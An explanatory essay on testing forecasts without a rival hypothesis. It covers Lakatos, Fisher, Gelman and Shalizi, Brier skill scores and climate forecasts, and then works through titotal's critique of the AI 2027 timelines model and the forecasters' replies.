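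Comparison has limits too. In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Mayo asks what use it is to learn that one hypothesis is less likely than another on the data. Both may be bad, and the likelihood ratio gives no evidence for or against either. Hacking himself came to doubt that a ratio of a given size means the same strength of evidence in different problems, a difficulty that *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) tries to resolve.

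### Lakatos on falsification

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos also demanded a rival, though for a different reason. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) counted a theory as falsified only when another theory predicts new facts, explains everything the old one got right, and has had some of its new predictions confirmed. "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory," he wrote. In his view, refuting a theory without offering an alternative shows only that its defenders have not yet thought of a way to rescue it.

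Defenders of a theory can usually explain away a failed prediction, because the theory yields predictions only with further assumptions, and they can blame those instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the case of Mercury, whose orbit shifts in a way that Newton's mechanics cannot explain unless an unseen body is pulling on the planet. Astronomers knew this for decades and found no such body, but they did not abandon Newton until Einstein offered a replacement. Lakatos thought they were right. Astronomers had also been right to be patient with Copernicus. If the Earth moves, the nearest stars should appear to shift over the year, and nobody detected that shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published.

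When a predicted milestone is missed, the forecaster can make a similar defence, perhaps blaming a shortage of chips rather than the assumed rate of progress. But most forecasts have a weaker record than Newton's theory, which had allowed Edmond Halley to calculate when and where a comet would return. Any successor to Newton's theory had to account for successes like that. A forecast of when a new technology will arrive seldom has any, so a reader loses much less by giving it up.

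Lakatos also probably did not mean his rule to cover everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to his treatment of Marxism. He thought Marxists had made bold predictions that failed and had then explained each failure after the event. He called such a research programme "degenerating", and he seems to have thought that people could reasonably give up Marxism even if no other theory predicted the fate of capitalism. By that standard, people can reasonably give up a forecast, even without a rival, if the forecaster moves the date after every failure and the revised models never predict anything new that comes true.

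### Testing a forecast on its own

The statistician Ronald Fisher developed significance tests, which need only one hypothesis. The tester chooses a test statistic, a number that summarises the data, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis were true. Fisher reasoned that if the p-value is tiny, either something very rare has happened or the hypothesis is false.

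Suppose a forecaster lists 20 milestones for the coming year and gives each a 90% chance. About 18 should occur, but only 12 do. If the milestones are independent, the probability of 12 or fewer is about 1 in 2,400. Most people would stop trusting the 90% figures without asking whether anyone else had made a list. The test counts successes and ignores their order, so it also gives a sensible answer about the roulette wheel, where 100 double zeros in 3,800 spins is the expected number.

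The p-value of 1 in 2,400 is correct only if the milestones are independent, and milestones in one technology tend to share causes. A single delay in building data centres could hold up eight of them at once. In that case the forecaster has made one mistake rather than eight, and the true p-value may be far higher.

In 1980 the statistician George Box argued for testing of this kind within Bayesian statistics, where many people thought it had no place. Scientists, in his account, should use Bayes' rule to estimate quantities inside a model, but should criticise the model itself by asking whether it could plausibly have produced the data. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, developed the idea. They fit a model to the data y, use the fitted model to simulate many replicated data sets y^rep, and compare these with the real one. If T is a test statistic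 that is large when the fit is poor, the p-value is

Pr(T(y^rep) > T(y) | y)

In practice they prefer to look at graphs. In one study, Gelman and his colleagues modelled how income affected voting in each American state. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others, but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted the model's curves against survey responses, the poor fit discredited the model before anyone had written down another. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

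Gelman and Shalizi give an example from physics. By the beginning of the twentieth century, Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and several other anomalies had made it clear that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. Physicists today agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics cannot both be exactly right, because the two are incompatible, yet there is no accepted replacement. This seems a fairer description of Mercury's role than Lakatos's, since astronomers could know that Newton's theory was in difficulty while they went on using it.

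One contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls Gelman's position "falsificationist Bayesianism". Gelman and Shalizi assume that all models in social science are false and that enough data would expose any of them, so they don't treat every failed test as important and test to learn *how* a model fails. For a critic of a dated forecast, the useful failures are the ones that affect the date. Gelman and Shalizi also follow Mayo in asking how severe a test was, that is, how likely it was to detect an error if there was one. By that standard, a forecaster gains little credit from a milestone that was expected on almost any view of the technology.

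### The alternatives that testers have in mind

Many Bayesians reply that such tests implicitly assume a rival. Gelman and Shalizi quote a textbook by the statistician Mark Schervish, which says that pure significance tests "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". On this view, anyone who thinks a model outside the current set could be true should add it to the set, give it a prior and apply Bayes' rule.

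The choice of test statistic supports this reply. Someone who counts the heads in 1,000 coin tosses is looking for bias. If heads and tails alternate, there are exactly 500 heads and the coin passes, though something is plainly wrong. To catch the problem, the tester must count how often the result switches, and would think of doing so only after suspecting a pattern. Sober makes a related point about long runs of tails, which are evidence for a fair coin over one that favours heads, but evidence against a fair coin when the alternative is one that favours tails.

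A small p-value may not support any available alternative. A reader of Gelman's blog gave a mathematical example in a comment on *The notorious N.H.S.T. presents mo p-values mo problems* (2016), which has a close parallel in forecasting. Suppose a forecaster says that a technology will arrive within the next 100 months, with an equal chance for each month, and it arrives in the last one. Under that forecast, an arrival that late had a probability of only 1%. But if the only rivals are forecasters who moved the same 100-month window earlier or later, each of them gave that month a probability of either 1% or zero. None did better than the original forecaster, so the small p-value is not a reason to prefer any of them.

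Some statisticians still defend the logic of the tests. Widaman (2023), for example, denies in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing* that the argument loses its force when probabilities are put into it. Gelman and Shalizi answer the Bayesian reply differently, arguing that nobody can list every model that might be true. Bayes' rule can only redistribute belief among the hypotheses on the list, and if all of them are false, it gradually concentrates belief on whichever fits best, which may still be far from the truth.

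Suppose the earlier example had five independent milestones, that the group gave each a 10% chance and the default gave each 2%, and that all five occurred. The likelihood ratio is 5⁵, or 3,125 to one in the group's favour. Yet the group had given this outcome only a 1 in 100,000 chance. A sensible reader would conclude that both forecasts were much too slow. The AI Futures Project reasoned this way in November 2026, after an estimated speed-up in AI research that was very unlikely even under its most aggressive forecast.

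A Bayesian can reach the same conclusion by reserving some belief for "neither". Suppose the reader began with 70% on the group's forecast, 25% on the default and 5% on neither. The effect of the five milestones on these beliefs depends on how probable the milestones were if neither forecast was right, which nobody knows exactly. If that probability was 1 in 100, the chance that neither is right rises from 5% to 99%. It rises to 88% if the probability was 1 in 1,000, and to 42% if it was 1 in 10,000. Gelman and Shalizi cite this sensitivity as one reason that adding "none of the above" to the list is more than a small technical repair.

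The Bayesians are right that a test is useful only if some other explanation would make the data less surprising. But that explanation can be as vague as "progress is faster than either of them assumed". A critic can have good reason to believe this and still have no idea what date to propose instead.

### Faults that anyone can check

Some faults in a forecast can be found without waiting for later events. A forecaster might say that a technology needs computers 64 times as powerful as today's, that their power doubles every year, and that the technology is therefore four years away. Since 64 is six doublings, the answer should be six years. Correcting the mistake produces a new date, but that date follows from the forecaster's own assumptions, and the critic need not believe it.

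A forecast can also be shown wrong without a rival if it contradicts itself. If a forecaster gives a technology a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, at least one figure is wrong, because every arrival by 2030 is also an arrival by 2035. The contradiction does not show which figure is wrong.

A third fault is a poor fit to the past. A growth curve can pass through the latest measurement and still imply that the systems of five years ago were far better or worse than they were. The forecaster then has to explain why the curve should hold in the future when it fails for past years.

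Lastly, a model's results may barely depend on its inputs. If a forecaster cites a measurement of current systems as evidence for a date, but the model gives nearly the same date with a very different measurement, the measurement does not support the date. A critic should first work out how far the date ought to move, because under fast exponential growth even a large error in an input shifts the date by only a few years, as Moravec protests in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Poor fits and insensitivity to inputs were central to the dispute over the *AI 2027* model.

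None of these findings depends on how probable the evidence would be under another hypothesis, so Sober's argument does not apply to them. They are undercutting objections, so the date may still turn out to be right.

### Brier scores and skill scores

Once the outcome is known, anyone can grade a probability forecast. The usual measure comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. If a forecaster gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to N events, and each outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the Brier score is the average squared error:

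BS = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A Brier score means little by itself, because some events are much easier to forecast than others. Nobody deserves admiration for predicting that it will not rain tomorrow in the Sahara. A skill score therefore compares the forecaster with a default forecast for the same events:

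Skill = 1 − BS/BS(default)

A skill score of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it did as well as the default, and a negative score means it did worse. The score has no lower limit.

In the invented case, the group gave a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and the default forecast gave 20%. If the technology arrives by then, the group's Brier score is 0.4², or 0.16, and the default's is 0.8², or 0.64, so the group's skill relative to the default is 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75. If it does not, the scores are 0.36 and 0.04, and the group's skill is 1 − 0.36/0.04 = −8.

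The score of −8 is so low mostly because the default's 20% was close to the outcome of 0, which makes the denominator very small. The likelihood ratio better shows what the reader has learned. The group's forecast made arrival three times as probable as the default did, and non-arrival half as probable. A reader who began with even odds between the two should therefore end with 75% on the group's forecast if the technology arrives, and 33% if it doesn't.

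Skill scores become informative over many events, provided that the Brier scores are averaged before they are divided. Suppose the group makes many independent forecasts of 60%, the default is always 20%, and 60% of the events happen. The group's average Brier score is 0.24 and the default's is 0.40, which gives a skill score of 0.4. Averaging the skill scores of the separate events would instead give 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × (−8), or −2.75, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem worse than the default. It takes about eight or nine independent events, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the 60% forecast over the 20% one, but the arrival of a new technology is a single event.

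### Simple rivals that win

A skill score needs a rival forecast, but the rival can be a simple default that takes almost no work to produce. A critic who knows nothing else about a trend can use Lindy's law, which predicts that the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The critic doesn't have to believe this default, because if an elaborate model does no better than a crude rule, there is not yet any reason to trust what the elaboration adds.

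Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, tested a large economic model built by the Federal Reserve Board, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. The model used equations for how the parts of the American economy affect one another. Simple time-series models, which forecast each quantity from its own past values and contain no economic theory, could predict more accurately than the large model.

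A simple model known to be false can forecast better than the true model with estimated coefficients, partly because complicated models have more to estimate. Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, work this out for a linear model with k coefficients, estimated from T observations with noise of variance σ². The average squared error is σ²(1 − k/T) on the data used to fit the model and about σ²(1 + k/T) on new data. With ten coefficients and 40 observations, the error is 0.75σ² on the original data and about 1.25σ² on new data. Each added coefficient improves the fit to the past but makes the forecasts worse unless it captures something important.

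The economist David Hendry told Ericsson (2016), in *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, that he had come to think sudden changes in the average level of a series mattered more. Suppose a quantity has hovered around 2 for years, then jumps to 5 and stays there. A model fitted to the old average keeps predicting a return to 2 and is wrong every time. A forecaster who assumes no change is wrong once, at the jump, and then roughly right. The British Treasury had this problem after a 1986 law made credit easier to get. Consumers borrowed and spent more than they earned for about three years, while models of the kind it used predicted that spending was about to fall because it was high.

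Losing to a simple rule does not prove that a model has the causes wrong. Hendry says that a model can miss a jump of this kind and still be a good guide to the effects of a policy, and *Deciding between alternative approaches in macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2018) concludes that forecasting performance cannot reliably distinguish good models from bad ones. The ranking can also depend on what the scorer measures. When Ericsson compared two models of the oil price, the first had more than four times the average squared error of the second on forecasts of the price level, but less than half when he scored the same forecasts as changes in price. Nelson's result was a strong objection to relying on the large model's predictions, but a much weaker one to its account of how the economy works.

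### "No change" and the climate

Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, applied the same kind of test to global warming. Their default forecast was that the global average temperature in any future year would be the same as in the year of the forecast. Using measurements from 1850 to 2007, they found that this rule missed by an average of 0.18°C for forecasts 20 years ahead and 0.24°C for forecasts 50 years ahead. They argued that errors this small left little room for improvement.

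They then tested a projection that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had made in 1992, of steady warming by 0.03°C a year. For each test they divided the total error of the projected rate by the total error of "no change", so a figure below 1 favours the IPCC:

| Test | Temperature data | Error relative to "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast from 1991, for 1992–2008 | Thermometers | 0.98 |
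| One forecast from 1991, for 1992–2008 | Satellites | 1.82 |
| Forecasts from every year, for 1992–2008 | Thermometers | 0.84 |
| Forecasts from every year, for 1992–2008 | Satellites | 0.95 |
| One forecast from 1850, for 1851–1975 | Thermometers | 10.1 |
| Forecasts from every year, for 1851–1975 | Thermometers | 7.67 |

The results for the years after the projection are close, apart from one satellite comparison, and the IPCC's rate did slightly better when Green and colleagues used every available starting year. The striking figures all come from tests on 1851 to 1975, for which they imagined scientists in 1850 who had noticed industrialisation and projected warming of 0.03°C a year. But the IPCC had projected that rate for the century after 1990, assuming that emissions would keep growing, and greenhouse gases had built up far more slowly in the nineteenth century. Over 125 years the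 rate amounts to 3.75°C of warming, which no climate scientist believed had happened. Green and colleagues described the exercise as an illustration of how to validate a forecast, but it tested a claim the IPCC had not made.

Climate scientists had already objected to an earlier critique by Green and Armstrong, replying on the blog RealClimate that IPCC projections had beaten a forecast of no change. A more sympathetic study by two forecasting researchers, *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (Fildes and Kourentzes, 2011), compared a well-established British climate model with several statistical ones. Some of these statistical models could follow a trend, unlike a forecast of no change. They did well and exposed weaknesses in the climate model, and combining the two approaches seemed best.

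Green and colleagues justified a forecast of no change partly with an 800,000-year record of Antarctic temperatures, which shows large irregular swings and no obvious trend. They called it a common but invalid belief that "things have changed" and that the past is no longer a guide. No change is a sensible default when nobody knows of a cause pushing the series in one direction, but it is a poor one when a known cause is growing, as greenhouse gases were. The same applies to a technology whose developers spend more on it every year, so a critic who wants a simple rival forecast would do better to extend the trend than to assume that progress stops.

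Later temperatures went against Green and colleagues' default of "no change". By 2024 the world was more than 0.8°C warmer than in 1991. The IPCC's rate implied 0.99°C, which was somewhat too fast, but "no change" missed by several times as much. Green and colleagues had also turned their default into a forecast that every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5°C of 2008. They attached no probability to it, although their own figures showed that the rule had sometimes missed by more than 0.5°C. In 2023 and again in 2024, the global average was more than 0.5°C above its 2008 level. Those two years refuted the forecast because it allowed no exceptions, and Sober agreed that an observation can refute a forecast of that kind without a rival.

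## Can a critic defeat a forecasting model and offer none? The dispute over AI 2027

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. Titotal worked through the equations and code, found several faults that the forecasters later accepted, and declined to offer another model. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that theirs was the "least bad" model available and challenged others to do better. Their position closely resembles that of the research group with the 60% forecast, except that their model's faults are real and the forecasters have since published how their dates changed.

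### What the model forecast

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it had research engineers. The AI would not have to decide which experiments were worth running.

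Their simpler method extends the trend in time horizons. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at a success rate of 80%. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic guessed six weeks. Both estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last (superexponential growth), and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. They then added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap, and shortened the forecast because they expected AI systems to speed up AI research.

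Lifland put more weight on another method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR had also given to human experts. The forecasters estimated when AI systems would match the best human on these tasks, and then how many more months of progress it would take to reach a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimates were 18 months to reach month-long tasks, then 3 to handle large codebases, 6 to work without automatic feedback, 1.4 to manage several projects at once, 1.7 to specialise in a company's own work, 6.9 to become fast and cheap, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. The six steps after the first add up to 24.5 months. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own medians for those six steps, which add up to 62 months.

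A simulation drew values for the uncertain inputs many times over and recorded the dates that resulted. The forecasters also gave final estimates that allowed for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics. The table shows each median year for a superhuman coder, with the 80% interval in brackets:

| Forecast (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
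| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Final estimate | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All three final medians fall after March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that both FutureSearch and the AI Futures forecasters thought factors outside the models might greatly slow progress. *Comments on AI 2027* records a critic's complaint that the title was therefore very odd, because if the forecasters were right, their warning would be "falsified immediately before it is needed". One of the forecasters answered that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's mode, and that neither Jurkovic nor FutureSearch's forecasters had written the scenario. The complaint is a fair criticism of the title, but it does not bear on the model.

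### A horizon that becomes infinite

Titotal's main target was the superexponential curve, which Lifland and Jurkovic had described in words without giving an equation. Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time, and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The first n doublings take

t = T₀[1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹] = T₀[1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]/a

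Solving for n gives the number of doublings by time t, and with it the horizon:

n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a)

H(t) = H₀ × 2ⁿ

As t approaches T₀/a, n grows without limit and the horizon becomes infinite. With T₀ = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, this happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The formula has no sensible value after that. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

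The starting horizon does not appear in T₀/a, so it has little effect on the date. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold after 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, it takes 45 months. If the horizon doubled steadily every 4.5 months, the same change would delay the threshold by more than 13 years. A Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

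Lifland had answered a similar objection in May 2025. He thought the case for superexponential growth was stronger at long horizons, so anyone who entered a much shorter horizon should also give such growth a lower probability. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the experiment had exposed a fault, but added that nobody thought horizons were really that short. He also thought it acceptable for a model to produce nonsense after AI has transformed everything. These replies are reasonable as far as they go. The simulation stops using the curve once the horizon reaches the threshold, so the infinity alone does not refute the forecast.

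The choice of 10% for a is harder to defend. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, in the second half of 2032. At 20%, it would do so after 22.5 months, early in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no data for 10%, and the original simulation treated it as certain. The early dates from this curve came mostly from judgements about T₀ and a, and hardly at all from the measured 15 minutes. Titotal's objection therefore undercuts the support for those dates, but it does not show that horizons will grow more slowly.

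The probability assigned to the superexponential curve mattered as much as its shape. A commenter on the critique pointed out that nearly all the superexponential outcomes come before nearly all the others. Those outcomes have 45% of the probability, so the overall median needs only another 5 percentage points from the exponential outcomes, which also have 45%, and it falls among the fastest ninth of them. If the doubling time were the only uncertain input, Lifland's interval of 2.5 to 9 months would put the median at a doubling time of about 2.6 months, although his central estimate was 4.5. Widening the uncertainty about the exponential curve would make the median earlier. A forecaster who moved 35 points from the superexponential curve to the exponential one would have a median in the middle of the exponential outcomes.

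### The reasons for the curve

Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument was that tasks stop getting much harder as they get longer. They wrote that, for a person, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted this, especially for AI systems, because there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short jobs than for long ones. Mowshowitz sided with the forecasters, arguing that someone who can sustain an effort for a year has already solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten, and that an AI does not age or change its priorities. Neither side had measurements, so the disagreement seems to support wide uncertainty about the size of this effect more than any particular estimate of it.

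The forecasters also cited a recent speed-up. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with 7 months for 2019–2025. Titotal answered that the speed-up might be temporary or the start of a faster exponential, and that many accelerating curves would fit it. This reply also weakens the argument for one particular curve without showing that the curve is wrong.

Lifland and Jurkovic mistakenly argued that the case for acceleration was stronger because companies were releasing their models sooner after training than they used to. If companies held older models longer before release, they built those models earlier than the release dates suggest. The same progress then took more time, so the true trend is slower than it looks. Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew the argument, and Mowshowitz agreed that titotal was right.

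After the forecasters replied, titotal offered an argument closer to a rebuttal. On the median settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. Titotal asked what would cause the improvement, since computing power, data and staff barely change in five weeks and the model separately counts the help that AI gives to researchers. If the argument works, it is a reason to think the curve is false at very long horizons. It has less force against the dates, because the forecasters needed a horizon of only six weeks or ten years. Titotal had also withdrawn a claim that an AI able to do thousand-year tasks would be a superintelligence, after readers pointed out that some existing software had already taken a thousand person-years.

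### Running the model backwards

Both methods assume that AI speeds up AI research, slightly at first and then, once a superhuman coder exists, by a factor of 5.5 in Jurkovic's estimate or 8.5 in Lifland's. When Titotal ran this part of the model backwards from 2025, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. Titotal did not need a rival forecast to expose this internal contradiction, and blamed it on the equation, which nobody had justified.

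In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug. They had meant the *extra* speed due to AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, to grow exponentially. The code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, its value halfway should have been

1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^½ ≈ 1.87

but the code produced

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^½ ≈ 3.06

The intended formula approaches 1 going back in time, because AI's contribution shrinks to nothing. Progress in 2025 could then be at most 10% faster than in any earlier year, which agrees with Jurkovic's estimate. The formula in the code falls below 1, which would imply that AI once slowed researchers down. A commenter on the critique had suggested much the same fix in general terms, which was to separate human progress from AI progress and let only the AI part accelerate.

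Titotal had found the bug's symptom without offering a date, and fixing the bug still moved the model's median later by about nine months. But the corrected date depends on the forecasters' other assumptions, which titotal also rejected, so titotal is not committed to it.

Titotal also compared the curves with earlier AI systems. Once the model added the speed-up from AI research, the median superexponential curve did not match the record, and the exponential one matched it only loosely. Mowshowitz answered that the curves describe an acceleration that lies mostly in the future, and that making the equations fit the past as well did not seem worth the effort. But modelers who include a future change need a reason for its timing, and in the original version superexponential growth began whenever someone started the simulation. Lifland had already changed this in May, so that superexponential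 growth became more likely as the horizon lengthened. Titotal saw no justification for delaying it. Lifland replied that extending the horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than extending it from one day to ten, though the case is less clear for shorter tasks.

A graph published with the scenario did not come from the model. Its curve made each doubling 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. Lifland had chosen 15% so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at roughly the right point in the story. Kokotajlo had nevertheless cited a new AI system's score as consistent with the graph's prediction. He and Lifland apologised. Lifland said new systems would have been slightly above the trend on a more faithful curve, so correcting this mistake made the scenario look very slightly too slow.

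### The fit that the simulation did not use

For the RE-Bench method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best scores so far. If L is the ceiling, k the steepness and m the midpoint, the score at time t is

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

and the curve reaches a score s at

t = m + (1/k) × ln[s/(L − s)]

Lifland and Jurkovic counted a score of 1.5 as matching the best human, and assumed scores would level off at a ceiling of about 2. As the assumed ceiling falls towards 1.5, the predicted date gets later without limit, and with a ceiling of 1.4 AI systems would never match the best human. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year, but they had tested only ceilings well above 1.5. In December 2025 they added the words "within this range" to that claim.

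When titotal fitted all three numbers to the scores, the best-fitting curve was already close to its ceiling. Titotal did not believe this result either, but used it to show that nobody can find the ceiling of a logistic curve from data that end before the curve has clearly begun to bend. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a ceiling of 0.5 made no sense when known solutions scored 1. They are right, but this means they chose the ceiling by judgement rather than deriving it from the scores.

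The simulation did not use the fitted curve, which had given an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. Instead, Lifland had entered an interval from September 2025 to January 2031 in the code, and Jurkovic had entered one from August 2025 to November 2026. Titotal at first wrote that the forecasters had left this input out of their write-up, and called the omission a falsehood. The input was in a table, and titotal later published a correction and apologized. Titotal still maintained that readers would think the fit had determined the dates, and Lifland agreed to clarify that it had not.

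Mowshowitz thought a forecaster may reasonably start from a calculation and then depart from it, though he found Jurkovic's interval unreasonably early. He also proposed a sensible test for such complaints, that forecasters need to justify a choice only if it affects the outcome. By that test, the exact ceiling hardly mattered, since the simulation did not use it, but replacing the fit with judgement did. Titotal's objection undercuts the forecast by showing that the RE-Bench scores supported the dates much less than they appeared to. It does not show whether the dates were too early, and Lifland's interval extended four years beyond the fitted one.

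### Six curves through the same data

Finally, titotal drew six curves that could all claim to fit METR's measurements, provided that one accepted a plausible story for playing down some of the data. The dates are when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland required:

| Story behind the curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, starting from the recent fast rate | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
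| The *AI 2027* superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's median inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-term rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| A logistic curve that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Titotal endorsed none of these and did not think them equally likely. The most telling comparison was between a fitted version of the superexponential curve and the gradual acceleration in the table, each with three adjustable numbers. The two were almost indistinguishable over the period with data, but by 2030 the first had an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal counted nine parameters in the simpler *AI 2027* method and about five more in the other.

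Mowshowitz accepted that many curves fit the data, but said that the forecasters had not relied on METR's measurements alone. Most of their parameters were also judgements about the future, so they were not free to adjust the curve to fit past data. That is a fair answer to a charge of overfitting, but it also confirms titotal's larger point that the data had not determined the choice of curve.

The six curves are a reason to doubt any confident date, but they do not make an early one improbable. Four of them reach Jurkovic's threshold before 2030. One commenter noted that even steady doubling, with no acceleration, allowed for a superhuman coder within a few years. Evidence since then has weakened the case for both the fastest and the slowest curves. The AI Futures Project was still forecasting in August 2026 when AI would be able to replace a company's programmers, so the curves that reached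 a superhuman coder by mid-2026 were too fast. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace counts against the curve that levels off, and suggests that steady doubling at the long-term rate was too slow.

### Titotal's refusal and the forecasters' reply

Titotal wrote, "I am not going to propose an alternate model," and thought any attempt would probably be shaky too. Titotal was confident of a few things, such as that AI would not explosively improve its own software without more hardware, but found it hard to turn such beliefs into a probability for each year. Titotal thought publishing figures would encourage overconfidence and leave people unprepared if events were stranger than anyone had imagined, and recommended plans that would still work under extreme uncertainty.

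This position is consistent for someone whose objections are undercutting ones. A critic can show that a curve does not depend on its starting point without knowing when a superhuman coder will arrive. But the remark about explosive self-improvement rebuts part of the forecast, since the forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development, so titotal did have a burden of proof there. The critique gave no argument for the remark. Readers asked for one, including a reader who put the chance of such an explosion at about 50%, and Mowshowitz made the same complaint.

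Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded the misleading graph, the mistaken argument about release dates and the inconsistent treatment of RE-Bench. They also agreed they should have made clear that even their "exponential" case accelerates, because of the speed-up from AI research. They paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewards finding errors. But they did not think the criticisms overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland's updated model still gave this a probability of roughly 25–40%, and more than 10% without any superexponential growth in the horizon itself.

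The claim that 2027 should be taken seriously is harder to undermine than a prediction that the event will probably happen that year. Showing that the data allow many other years is a strong objection to the prediction, but to refute the weaker claim a critic has to show that the probability of 2027 is very low, and titotal did not try to. The 10% figure comes from the model under attack, so it can't settle the matter alone. But the six curves also leave room for 2027, and titotal's call to respect uncertainty makes it harder to rule the year out.

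The two sides also disagreed about how to model things that nobody has measured. Titotal, as a physicist normally would, wanted either good theoretical reasons for each part of a model or evidence that the model matched existing data. Lifland and Kokotajlo said this was impossible without leaving out factors that obviously matter, and Lifland strongly favoured adjusting the inputs by intuition. Mowshowitz thought titotal was holding a forecast about human institutions to the standards of physics. He argued that people have to act on some expectation of the future, and that an explicit estimate with reasons is more useful than an unstated one.

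This defends the use of judgement, but it changes what kind of evidence the forecast provides. Thane Ruthenis, a user of the forum LessWrong, explained in a comment that it is some evidence if able people with a good record feel a date is about right and can find functions that agree with them, but not the same evidence as a straightforward extension of a measured trend. Ruthenis had already been giving weight to the forecasters' intuitions, and gave none to the modelling. A reader who counted both would be counting the intuitions twice. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the inputs to his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and he accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason for distrust. He also said that the modelling had changed his own dates and Kokotajlo's, which it could not have done if it had only reproduced what they already believed.

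### Is "least bad" a defence?

Lifland and Kokotajlo called their work the state of the art, and added that critiques without a rival model were useful too. They argued that publishing the least bad model, even one with serious flaws, let readers see where the dates in *AI 2027* came from and gave other people something to improve. The dispute supports the first point, since titotal needed access to the code to find that the simulation ignored the RE-Bench fit.

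Both are reasons to publish a model, but not to believe its output. Ruthenis objected that analysis "isn't graded on a curve", meaning that a poor argument does not become a good one because others are worse. Suppose that every published model for some technology assumes a growth rate its author made up, and that one model contains fewer arithmetical mistakes than the rest. That model is the least bad, but the date it predicts still depends on an invented number.

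Lifland accepted that a model's absolute quality matters, but thought its quality relative to other models also mattered when deciding whether to publish and publicise it. He said he probably found this one more useful than Ruthenis did. Mowshowitz took a position between them. He agreed that even the least bad model has to reach some minimum quality, but thought this one did. He had seen no better attempt, and thought most public statements about the future of AI would collapse much faster under the same scrutiny.

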